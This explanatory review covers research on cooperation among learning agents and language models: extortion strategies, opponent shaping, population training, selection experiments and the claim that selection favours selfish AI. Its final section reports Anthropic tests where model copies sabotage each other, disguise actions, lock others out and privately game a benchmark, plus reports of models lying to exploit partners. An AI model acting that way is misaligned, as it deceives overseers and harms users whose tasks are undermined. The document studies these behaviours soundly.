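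Against a partner who always cooperates, this extortioner settles into cooperating in 7/11 of rounds. It earns 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5, or about 3.73 points per round, and the partner earns 7/11 × 3, or about 1.91. If the partner always defects, both players get only 1 point per round. A learner that cares only about its own score will therefore tend to learn to cooperate, even though the extortioner gains three points for every point the learner gains. The extortioner could briefly earn 5 points per round by always defecting, but the learner would then stop cooperating.

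People can end up in the same position. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games in which people played against computer strategies, some extortionate and some generous. More than half of the extortioners averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion scored higher than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

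### Training with learners and fixed strategies

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a way to train selfish agents so that extortion leads to cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each game lasts 100 rounds.

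An agent plays half its training games with another learner and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. The fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must work this out from the partner's moves.

The researchers tried two learning methods on small networks that remember the game so far. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent learns to raise its own reward. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict how games unfold, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and favours moves that lead to more points. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

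The agents defected when each trained with only one other learner and no fixed strategies. They also defected when they kept the mixed set of partners but were told at the start of each game who their partner was, through either the fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner. The first comparison is slightly less conclusive for PPI, because the researchers also removed the fixed strategies from the games used to pretrain its network. A2C agents had no such pretraining and also defected.

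Two learners adapting to each other learned to defect, which counts against the simplest version of the population claim. To cooperate, the agents needed varied partners and had to be unsure whom they were facing.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues had already proposed in 2025 that extortion could lead to cooperation. In their account, some agents learn quickly and naively, while others slowly learn to influence them. Each of Weis and colleagues' agents does both. It adapts quickly within a game by remembering what has happened, with its weights fixed, and slowly between games as training changes those weights. Weis and colleagues tested each step of the argument separately.

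They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies. Most of these strategies respond too weakly to make steady cooperation worthwhile, but they respond in different ways, so no single way of playing is best against all of them. The agent learned to identify its partner early in a game and then play the best reply. Adapting like this, without any change to the agent's weights, is called in-context learning.

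The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent cooperated when its partner made cooperation more rewarding, the new agent learned to extort it. With PPI, the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. An A2C extortioner did better against an A2C victim, earning about 1.25, apparently through a more irregular strategy.

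Finally, two agents that had learned extortion were trained against each other. Each agent pressured the other into cooperating more during a game, and training then reinforced this cooperation in both agents' weights. The PPI pairs ended up cooperating.

Press and Dyson's example helps explain why players might abandon extortion. If two players both use it, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so they earn 1 point each, as if they had always defected. If one player switches to always cooperating, its score rises to 1.91, so each has a reason to become more cooperative. A player can also do this while still making its cooperation conditional. With an extortion factor of 1 instead of 3, the same formula can produce tit-for-tat, and two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating earn 3 each.

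This argument doesn't guarantee cooperation. A player whose partner has given in completely does best by defecting every time, so both players need to stay able to retaliate. In the A2C version of the last experiment, the pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later ended up defecting against each other, depending on their random starting points. The full mixture of partners may work better partly because the fixed strategies keep giving agents a reason to adapt.

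The trained agents did not cooperate with everyone. Partway through training, agents from both methods tried to extort their partner at the start of a game. They became more cooperative with other learners, but defected heavily once they identified a partner with a fixed strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, didn't reciprocate. They had learned that cooperating benefits them when their partner responds to it. That is valuable among equals, but it doesn't amount to being disposed to treat new partners well.

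### One skill, two uses

A recent experiment shows how differently an agent can treat different partners. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to find a learning rule instead of writing one by hand. The rule, called DUOS, updates an agent's strategy after each 20-round match, using only the agent's own payoffs and its partner's observed actions.

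When DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers had DUOS play a fixed copy of its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore won cooperation by changing its behaviour as its partner learned. When DUOS played a copy of itself, the two reached 99.8% mutual cooperation.

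Copies of DUOS may cooperate partly because they shared a reward in training. DUOS trained with copies of itself 40% of the time, and in those games both copies received the average of their two scores, which favoured cooperation. With naive learners, DUOS received only its own score and learned to exploit them. DUOS also cooperated with agents from separate training runs, so it didn't need an exact copy, but those agents had also trained with averaged scores.

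In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) used similar influence to benefit both the agent and its partner. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move, then adds the value it expects for itself to the value it would expect in its partner's place. It also learns an adversarial strategy that subtracts the partner's value, and switches to that strategy when cooperating would leave it open to exploitation.

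Once this agent was trained, the researchers could freeze it and use it to teach ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected to cooperate with it. This gives some support for training a single model well, because one fixed agent can change what others learn if it responds to them in the right way. However, the researchers built the agent's concern for its partner into its calculation, so that concern didn't emerge from interaction with other agents.

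### Changing partners at random

*Population-based learning in simple stochastic games* (Merrill and McAvoy, 2025) offers the best evidence here for the population claim, because its agents were all naive learners with no concern for others. Merrill and McAvoy simulated 50 agents that remembered only the previous round of play and adjusted their strategies to raise their own scores. In some runs, each agent kept the same partner throughout. In others, the researchers shuffled the pairs after each learning step, during which each pair played a whole repeated game.

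In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with fixed partners learned to defect almost at once. The shuffled agents also moved towards defection at first, but most later became cooperative. The same thing happened in a game where agents chose how much to help and moderate help produced the greatest total benefit. The shuffled agents settled on moderate help, so they hadn't just learned to help as much as possible.

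Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often keep cooperating after a partner has defected. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by mistake. They then take turns exploiting each other, each averaging 2.5 points instead of 3, until one of them forgives. In the simulation, extortionate strategies dominated early on, and learners that both used them pushed each other towards defection. Forgiving agents helped them return to cooperation. Shuffling mattered because agents stuck in mutual defection could escape it by meeting new partners.

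Populations of about ten agents were enough to reach cooperation consistently, but the agents' starting strategies mattered more than population size. Neural networks that started with moderate strategies often failed to sustain cooperation, while those that started with more extreme and varied ones succeeded. For agents that stored their strategies in simple tables, too much variety hurt cooperation, because an agent that nearly always makes the same move gets almost no evidence that another would be better.

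Earlier experiments had found that random matching leads to defection. In a 2020 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents playing single-round games learned to cooperate only when they could choose their partners. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that the single-round games, the learning method or too little training may explain the difference. The single round is a plausible cause, since partners who never meet again can't reward cooperation or punish defection.

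Bouteiller and colleagues tested random matching on a much larger scale, with 200,000 agents playing one-shot games. In the stag hunt, a selfish agent does best by joining a willing partner. A population of naive learners still settled on hunting alone, while a population of LOLA learners settled on hunting together. In a mixed population, enough LOLA learners could also lead the naive ones to hunt together. Having many partners therefore didn't make up for naive learning.

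Given these findings, Weis and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the agents needed partners that never learned or just more kinds of partner. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, each agent had only one other learner to train with, much like Merrill and McAvoy's fixed pairs. A larger group of varied learners with changing partners might have reached cooperation without any fixed strategies.

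### Changing what agents value

Other researchers have changed the rewards instead of the partners. In 2019 Jane Wang and colleagues used evolution to find rewards that would make selfish learners cooperate. Morri and colleagues describe these as intrinsic motivations, which are extra rewards that an agent generates for itself. Each agent learned its behaviour during its life, while a separate reward network evolved over generations. Cooperation improved most when everyone in a group shared the same reward network and the researchers selected networks by the success of the whole group. When they instead selected each agent's network by its own success and matched agents at random, the groups did poorly. Group selection was the important factor, as in Muir's experiment with caged hens, but here it acted on what the agents valued.

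In 2020, Bowen Baker of OpenAI trained agents while randomly varying how much each benefited from the others' rewards, and left them uncertain about these relationships. A partner might be a friend, a rival or indifferent, and an agent had to judge which from the partner's behaviour. When Baker tested the agents with purely selfish rewards, they still reciprocated, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in more complex games. Many situations in training had rewarded agents for helping a partner, so they had reason to learn to recognise such situations. The uncertainty resembles the missing identity labels in Weis and colleagues' experiment, although Baker's agents sometimes had a direct stake in each other's success.

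Also in 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents lasting preferences about how rewards should be divided. Some cared mainly about their own reward and others about the group's. Agents from mixed populations tended to develop more general and more successful behaviour than agents from uniform ones. The researchers supplied the concern for others, so the population added variety, which gave each agent practice with both generous and selfish companions.

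The effect of a reward can also depend on which agents meet. In Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé's *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 64 agents lived in eight communities whose members shared all their artificial genes. An agent couldn't recognise its partners, so it had to treat them all alike. Some agents cooperated even when they received only their own payoffs, but cooperation was much higher when they also received a share of their relatives' payoffs, especially if they had few links to other communities. An agent that can't tell relatives from strangers will help both if most of its neighbours are relatives, and may stop helping if it moves to a community of strangers.

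Training in populations can also lead agents to divide up work without making them more generous, since specialists who benefit from each other's work don't have to give anything up. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) placed several "species" of agent on separate islands, with all members of a species sharing one network. When a species earned more reward on an island, more of its members went there in later games. The resulting crowding forced agents to find new ways of earning rewards. Leibo and colleagues report that this led to better division of labour than self-play.

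### More players and larger games

Most of the successful experiments had only two agents in each game, so an agent could retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else. Morri and colleagues chose two-player games for this reason. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents played a game in which each could give up some of its own reward to help another. A method in which agents learned reputations from direct experience and gossip did much better than LOLA and another opponent-shaping method.

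Some shaping methods may cope with larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one, Advantage Alignment, that can handle more than two agents and settings where each agent sees only part of what is happening. However, Lee and colleagues excluded it from their tournament because their version failed to reproduce the published results, and a second shaping method failed the same check. Their own rule, DUOS, had trouble outside simple games. In a grid world where agents collect coins and can hurt a partner by taking coins of the partner's colour, DUOS ended up learning much like an ordinary agent and no longer shaped its partner. Lee and colleagues think the form of the rule they used for that game was too restrictive.

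The networks are also tiny. Weis and colleagues' agents summarised the whole game so far in 128 numbers, and Merrill and McAvoy's remembered a single round. Weis and colleagues expect their approach to scale up because large models already adapt to what they see in context, and other researchers have begun to train language models against each other. But a more capable agent may notice that every game in Weis and colleagues' experiment ended after exactly 100 rounds, and cooperation could then unravel from the end, as in any repeated game of known length. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as close enough to an endless game for networks this small.

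## What training and selection do to groups of language models

Unlike those small networks, a language model starts with habits from human writing and post-training. These habits vary widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%.

A population can change cooperative behaviour through training, which alters a model's weights, or through selection, which changes which agents people use but not their weights.

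### Training a model against copies of itself

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning with self-play, rewarding each player only for its own score. The models played three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and its moves were renamed A and B so that a model couldn't simply recall the textbook game.

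In another game, two agents divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. Each named the amount it wanted, and if the total claims exceeded the supply, each agent received items in proportion to its claim.

The third game used the same rule to divide ten coins, but the agents could exchange messages before making their claims. Each held a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin was worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Since each agent wins half the time, both do best over many rounds if they tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins. The rules give the following average points per round, where "share" means claiming ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one.

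| | Partner shares | Partner always claims ten |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | 50 each | you 25, partner 52.5 |
| **You always claim ten** | you 52.5, partner 25 | 27.5 each |

Training led to greedy play in all three games, one of which was a prisoner's dilemma with a conversation added. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, every model began by scoring above the payoff for mutual defection, then gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before turning greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight from poor play to greedy play. In the coin game, agents kept telling the truth about their hands but claimed all the coins anyway.

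Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a much larger model with fixed weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it repeatedly stated that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed less. GPT-OSS-120B was running at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have prevented this mistake. The result still supports the worry that a model in training can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed one.

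Learning among other learners is therefore not enough to produce cooperation in language models, just as it was not enough in small networks. However, the partners in this experiment were all copies of one model, and Piche and colleagues didn't try the mixture of learners and fixed strategies that led Weis and colleagues' agents to cooperate.

### Giving credit for the partner's gains

To produce cooperation, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. LOLA, the earlier method for shaping how a partner learns, needs computation that grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment avoids this by assuming only that a partner tends to choose the moves with the highest expected reward for itself.

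Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each move credit equal to its advantage, the amount by which the agent's later score beats what it could have expected. Let *A*₁(*t*) be the agent's advantage from round *t* and *A*₂(*t*) its partner's. Advantage Alignment changes the credit to

*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* × *A*₂(*t*) × *S*, where *S* = *γA*₁(*t* − 1) + *γ*²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …

*S* is a running total of how much better or worse the agent has done than it expected. The discount *γ* is slightly less than 1, so recent rounds count most, and *β* sets the weight of the added term. This term gives extra credit to moves that help the agent's partner when the agent has been doing well, and to moves that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly.

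For example, suppose helping takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 2, with *β* at 1, *γ* at 0.9 and only one earlier round. If that round went 1 point better than expected, *S* is 0.9 and helping gets a credit of −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.62. If it went 1 point worse, the credit is −1 − 1.62 = −2.62. Training then makes helping more likely after good treatment and less likely after bad treatment, much like tit-for-tat.

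If *β* is too small, agents become greedy as before, but if it is too large, an agent can increase its credit by doing badly, because a negative *S* multiplied by a loss for the partner gives a positive number. The formula also requires the partner's rewards during training, but afterwards the model plays using only what it can see.

Piche and colleagues made two further changes. In about half the training games, the agent played against one of its stored earlier versions. To judge how well an agent could have expected to do, they also ran several games with the same random hands or item values and compared each result with the average of the others. They removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. The table shows the average reward when trained agents played each other.

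| | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Dividing coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone greedy | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Best possible | 3 | about 128 | 50 |
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **Without past selves** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **Without matched games** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **Without the added term** | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Agents trained with their past selves but without the added term, which rewards reciprocity, still ended up greedy. In the item game, the term failed without past selves, so the agents there needed both the term and some variety in their partners.

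The trained agents could also defend themselves against greedy agents, averaging 26.2 points in the coin game while the greedy agents got 30.0. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained to maximise both players' total reward got only 17.5 points, while the greedy agents got 50.6. That is less than the 25 points that sharing should bring, so these cooperators apparently gave up coins even when they held the winning hand. A new learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate with it.

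But the agents took advantage of partners who didn't defend themselves. When they divided items with unconditional cooperators, they got 134 points and their partners got 102.7. Like Weis and colleagues' agents, they had learned reciprocity but not a cooperative disposition.

The method is also fragile. It worked only on Qwen-2.5-7B, where about two in eight runs still ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo3 7B broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives a version for larger groups that adds a term for each partner, but the researchers didn't test it because all their games had two players. They also couldn't get the same behaviour by prompting alone. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

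### Ten generations of donors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on selection that used a donor game. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, a donor chose how much to give and its recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round and how generous the recipient's partner in that round had been before that.

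After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, while those running on GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five runs. Cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents rose in several runs, then fell sharply.

Even Claude's success depended on how much its first generation gave. Cooperation took hold in three of its five runs, where the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of what it had. In the other two, the first generation gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a society is bound to end in mutual defection, but five runs are too few to locate one.

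In another version of the experiment, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. More of Claude's runs succeeded with this option, although its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in about 14% of encounters and made everyone poorer.

It isn't clear that selection caused the changes. Generous agents may have survived more often because others rewarded them. But Claude may also tend to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, and GPT-4o less generous. The same trends would then appear even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of this bias in their data and couldn't rule it out.

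### A market with a control group

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison. Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When agents went bankrupt, Claude replaced them with new agents that used rewritten versions of prompts from the five most profitable survivors.

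One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token they wrote. A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round of it, the researchers removed two randomly chosen agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
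|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for mistakes** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge per token** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The starting agents went bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. At 37% accuracy, they lost an average of 215 units per round in the market with fines, and at 309 tokens, they lost 209 in the market that charged for tokens. Prompts spread if they avoided these losses. In the market with fines, these prompts asked for careful working, while in the market that charged for tokens they included lines like "You are a silent calculator". Claude needs to write out its working to do such sums reliably, so the agents that saved tokens also got more answers wrong.

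Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition. The rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. The best measure of selection is therefore the gap between each market and the neutral condition at the end. By that measure, fines raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and the charge per token lowered it by 57. Measured from the start, accuracy rose by 57 points with fines and fell by 27 with the charge.

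No agent knew the rules of its market or received any feedback, so none could have been trying to save money. The experiment shows how selection for one trait can change another that had no price, although it involves no social dilemma. If checking a partner's record takes tokens, for example, a market that charges for tokens might favour agents that trust or distrust everyone without checking.

Competition can also change agents without any selection among them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began misrepresenting their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

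### When 512 users copy their neighbours

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people choose assistants by copying each other. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. Each model then turned its strategies into short programs, so the researchers could run games with hundreds of players without querying the models again.

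All three games lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player could keep a point or contribute it to a pool that was doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gained 2 points if at least half the players gave up 1 point each. In the common resource game, players harvested a stock that regrew but disappeared for good if they all harvested intensively at the start. Players could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones.

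Each of 512 simulated users picked a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. After four games, each user compared scores with one other user chosen at random and copied that user's choices with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is how much higher the other user's score was. Scores ran from 0 to 1, so the chance of copying was 50% when scores were equal and at most 73%. Even a weak tendency to copy higher scorers can transform a population over 2,000 generations. The table shows where the populations settled. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total score and 100% for the best.

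| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| **Common resource** | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, except in the collective risk game. Small groups formed at random differ more from each other than large ones do. If half of all users are collective, on average one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and such a group can do very well. The chance of this for a group of 64 is about one in 18 billion billion, so nearly every large group is a similar mixture in which selfish users do better than collective ones.

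This can't be the whole explanation. With random groups of four, a quarter of the variation lies between groups. Each contribution produces 2 points, and a quarter of that is 0.5, less than the 1 point a player gives up to contribute, so players who always contributed would still become less common. The researchers also repeated the simulation with 16 games per generation instead of four, which should have evened out the luck of landing in a good group, but welfare changed by no more than 2 percentage points.

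Retaliation probably sustains much of the cooperation. Suppose your three partners in the public goods game contribute in the first round and then continue only if everyone contributed in the previous round. You earn 40 points over 20 rounds by always contributing. If you never contribute, you earn 2.5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, for a total of 21.5. A group of 64 almost always contains a defector, and partners this strict would stop contributing after a single defection. But if they tolerate one defector, that defector earns about 59 points, while each contributor earns about 39. Therefore, no level of strictness works well in a large group whose members can't tell who defected.

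The collective risk game went badly even in small groups because the total is highest when exactly half the players contribute. The collective strategies contributed more often than that, so selfish users could keep their points without endangering the target.

The attitude a user chose also mattered less than these labels suggest. In the common resource game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, and nearly half of them had told it to be selfish. Gemini's selfish strategies still preserved the stock in small groups. In groups of 64, its strategies reached only about half the possible welfare even when every player used a collective one, so a model that passes a test in a small group can still fail in a large one.

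### Pairs that can retaliate

Selection appears to favour cooperation much more when agents meet in pairs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four recent models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. The strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The study then used their scores in a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. In this process, high scorers are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent, until only one type remains.

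With four agents of each type, cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two. If scores made no difference, each type would take over at a rate equal to its starting share. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which aggressive agents took over across the 12 combinations. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

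| Starting population | Expected by chance | No errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 aggressive of 12** | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| **8 aggressive of 12** | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies show why cooperators can win even when they are a minority. Its aggressive agents averaged 1.02 points per round against each other and only 1.08 against cooperators, because the cooperators retaliated. Cooperators averaged 3.00 with each other and 2.90 with neutral agents. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, a cooperator therefore averages about 1.58 points and an aggressive agent 1.04. Errors reduce this advantage by causing cooperators to retaliate against each other.

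More reflection sometimes helped aggressive agents. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive agents earned 91% as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61%. In balanced populations without errors, the aggressive agents took over in 23% of runs, up from 2%.

Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains the contrast with Willis and colleagues' results. The number of players in each game is at least as plausible a cause. In a two-player game, retaliation falls on the player who defected, and the point or so that a defector gains at the start is negligible over 1,000 rounds. Tewolde and colleagues also found that selection led to nearly full cooperation when pairs played repeatedly.

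### Rivalry between teams

Competition between groups is thought to favour cooperation within them. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a related theory about people: that rivalry between groups and repeated interactions produce much more cooperation together than either does alone. They put six copies of a small model into a prisoner's dilemma tournament and varied only the matches and the instructions, with no training or selection.

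In one condition, every agent played every other agent and aimed for the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. The last condition combined the two, so agents played both teammates and rivals. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
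| **Phi-4** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, rivalry raised cooperation only when agents also played their own teammates, and most of the increase came from those matches. The increase may not reflect a greater willingness to make sacrifices. In the combined condition, agents were told to seek the highest team score as well as the highest personal score. Two teammates add 6 points to the team's total if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's score.

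Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of each match, when the opponent was unknown. Tonini and Galke read this as cooperation with strangers. But two of an agent's five opponents in that condition were teammates, so an agent that favoured its team had reason to cooperate in case the opponent was one of them. Cogito cooperated most under rivalry alone, but also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may not have understood what it was playing.

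### Whether selection will make AI selfish

Some researchers expect selection outside the laboratory to favour harmful AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases this argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three because they differ in goals and abilities, developers build new models from old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds.

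Hendrycks then argues that competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, so selection will determine which agents survive, and it usually favours selfish ones. For example, a firm might tell its agent to avoid getting caught breaking the law, rather than to obey it. That agent has more options than a law-abiding one, so it will tend to do better, and rivals will copy it. Even if some developers build considerate agents, less considerate agents would outcompete those. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but thinks AI development lacks the conditions for it.

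Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to describe behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Such behaviour often includes taking over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. An agent could be selfish in these ways and still cooperate reliably in every game described so far.

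The argument has started a dispute, which Pilgrim and colleagues summarise. In 2025, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich questioned how much natural selection can explain about advanced AI. In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who had helped develop the theory of major transitions, warned that AI able to evolve might cause a new transition. Boudry replied that such AI is "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat. Müller and his colleagues answered that the threat is too serious to leave to intuition. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao agree that evolving AI is dangerous but deny that selfishness is the reason.

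The comparison with domestication is a strong objection to treating selfishness as the default. Belyaev's foxes varied, inherited traits and reproduced at different rates, so they met Lewontin's conditions, yet they became tame because a breeder chose the tame ones. Companies and users also choose which AI systems to keep, and they can choose obliging ones. The experiments with pairs show that selection can favour cooperators even when nobody is selecting for cooperation, provided that partners can retaliate.

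However, selection favours only the traits that people select for. In the market that charged for tokens, nobody wanted wrong answers, but sellers were paid whether or not their answers were right. Careful selection also doesn't help when an agent's behaviour harms someone other than the person who chose it. Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that many AI assistants share. An assistant that sends requests as fast as it can serves its own user well but slows the service for everybody else. Its user has no reason to replace it, and other users have a reason to copy it. Similarly, programs competing to collect training data have already overwhelmed several small code-hosting sites. Selection would stop favouring such assistants if the service cut off any that exceeded a fair share.

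## Whether current models cooperate when they meet other agents

If a model can learn to cooperate by being trained alone, recent models should treat other agents well even if they never trained among them. It isn't clear which recent models have trained among other agents. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on directing several agents at once, for example, but that test doesn't show what its training included. Good results from recent models therefore can't prove that single-model training is enough, though bad results are easier to interpret because they show that a model's training, whatever it included, wasn't enough.

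### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's report of 13 August 2026 on multiagent systems describes a test based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of one model had four hours to rewrite the same Python program, and each had instructions to use a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

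With every model, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. In some runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up or all three agreed to a truce, and in the rest the conflict was never resolved.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a person to step in. This counts as cooperation because each agent gives up its chance to finish its own task to end a fight that could leave none of them with a working program.

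In some Mythos 5 runs, however, one agent won by force and only later agreed to a truce. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's misbehaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's, so a good individual rating doesn't rule out such episodes. More capable models can also use force faster.

A truce can also be unfair. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded gracefully and abandoned what their own users had asked for.

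### Sharing code and sharing facts

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, but the models worked together in different ways. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

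Coordination was easier when agents didn't depend on each other's work. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 agents shared a forum. They did about as well for the computing power they used as agents working separately, once Anthropic counted only flaws in the code that both groups had searched.

Another test required agents to pool what they knew. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same two good things about the first candidate, and each knows a different good thing about the second. Each agent therefore knows more in favour of the first candidate, but together they know four good things about the second and only two about the first. In tests with this structure, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was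 nearly always right.

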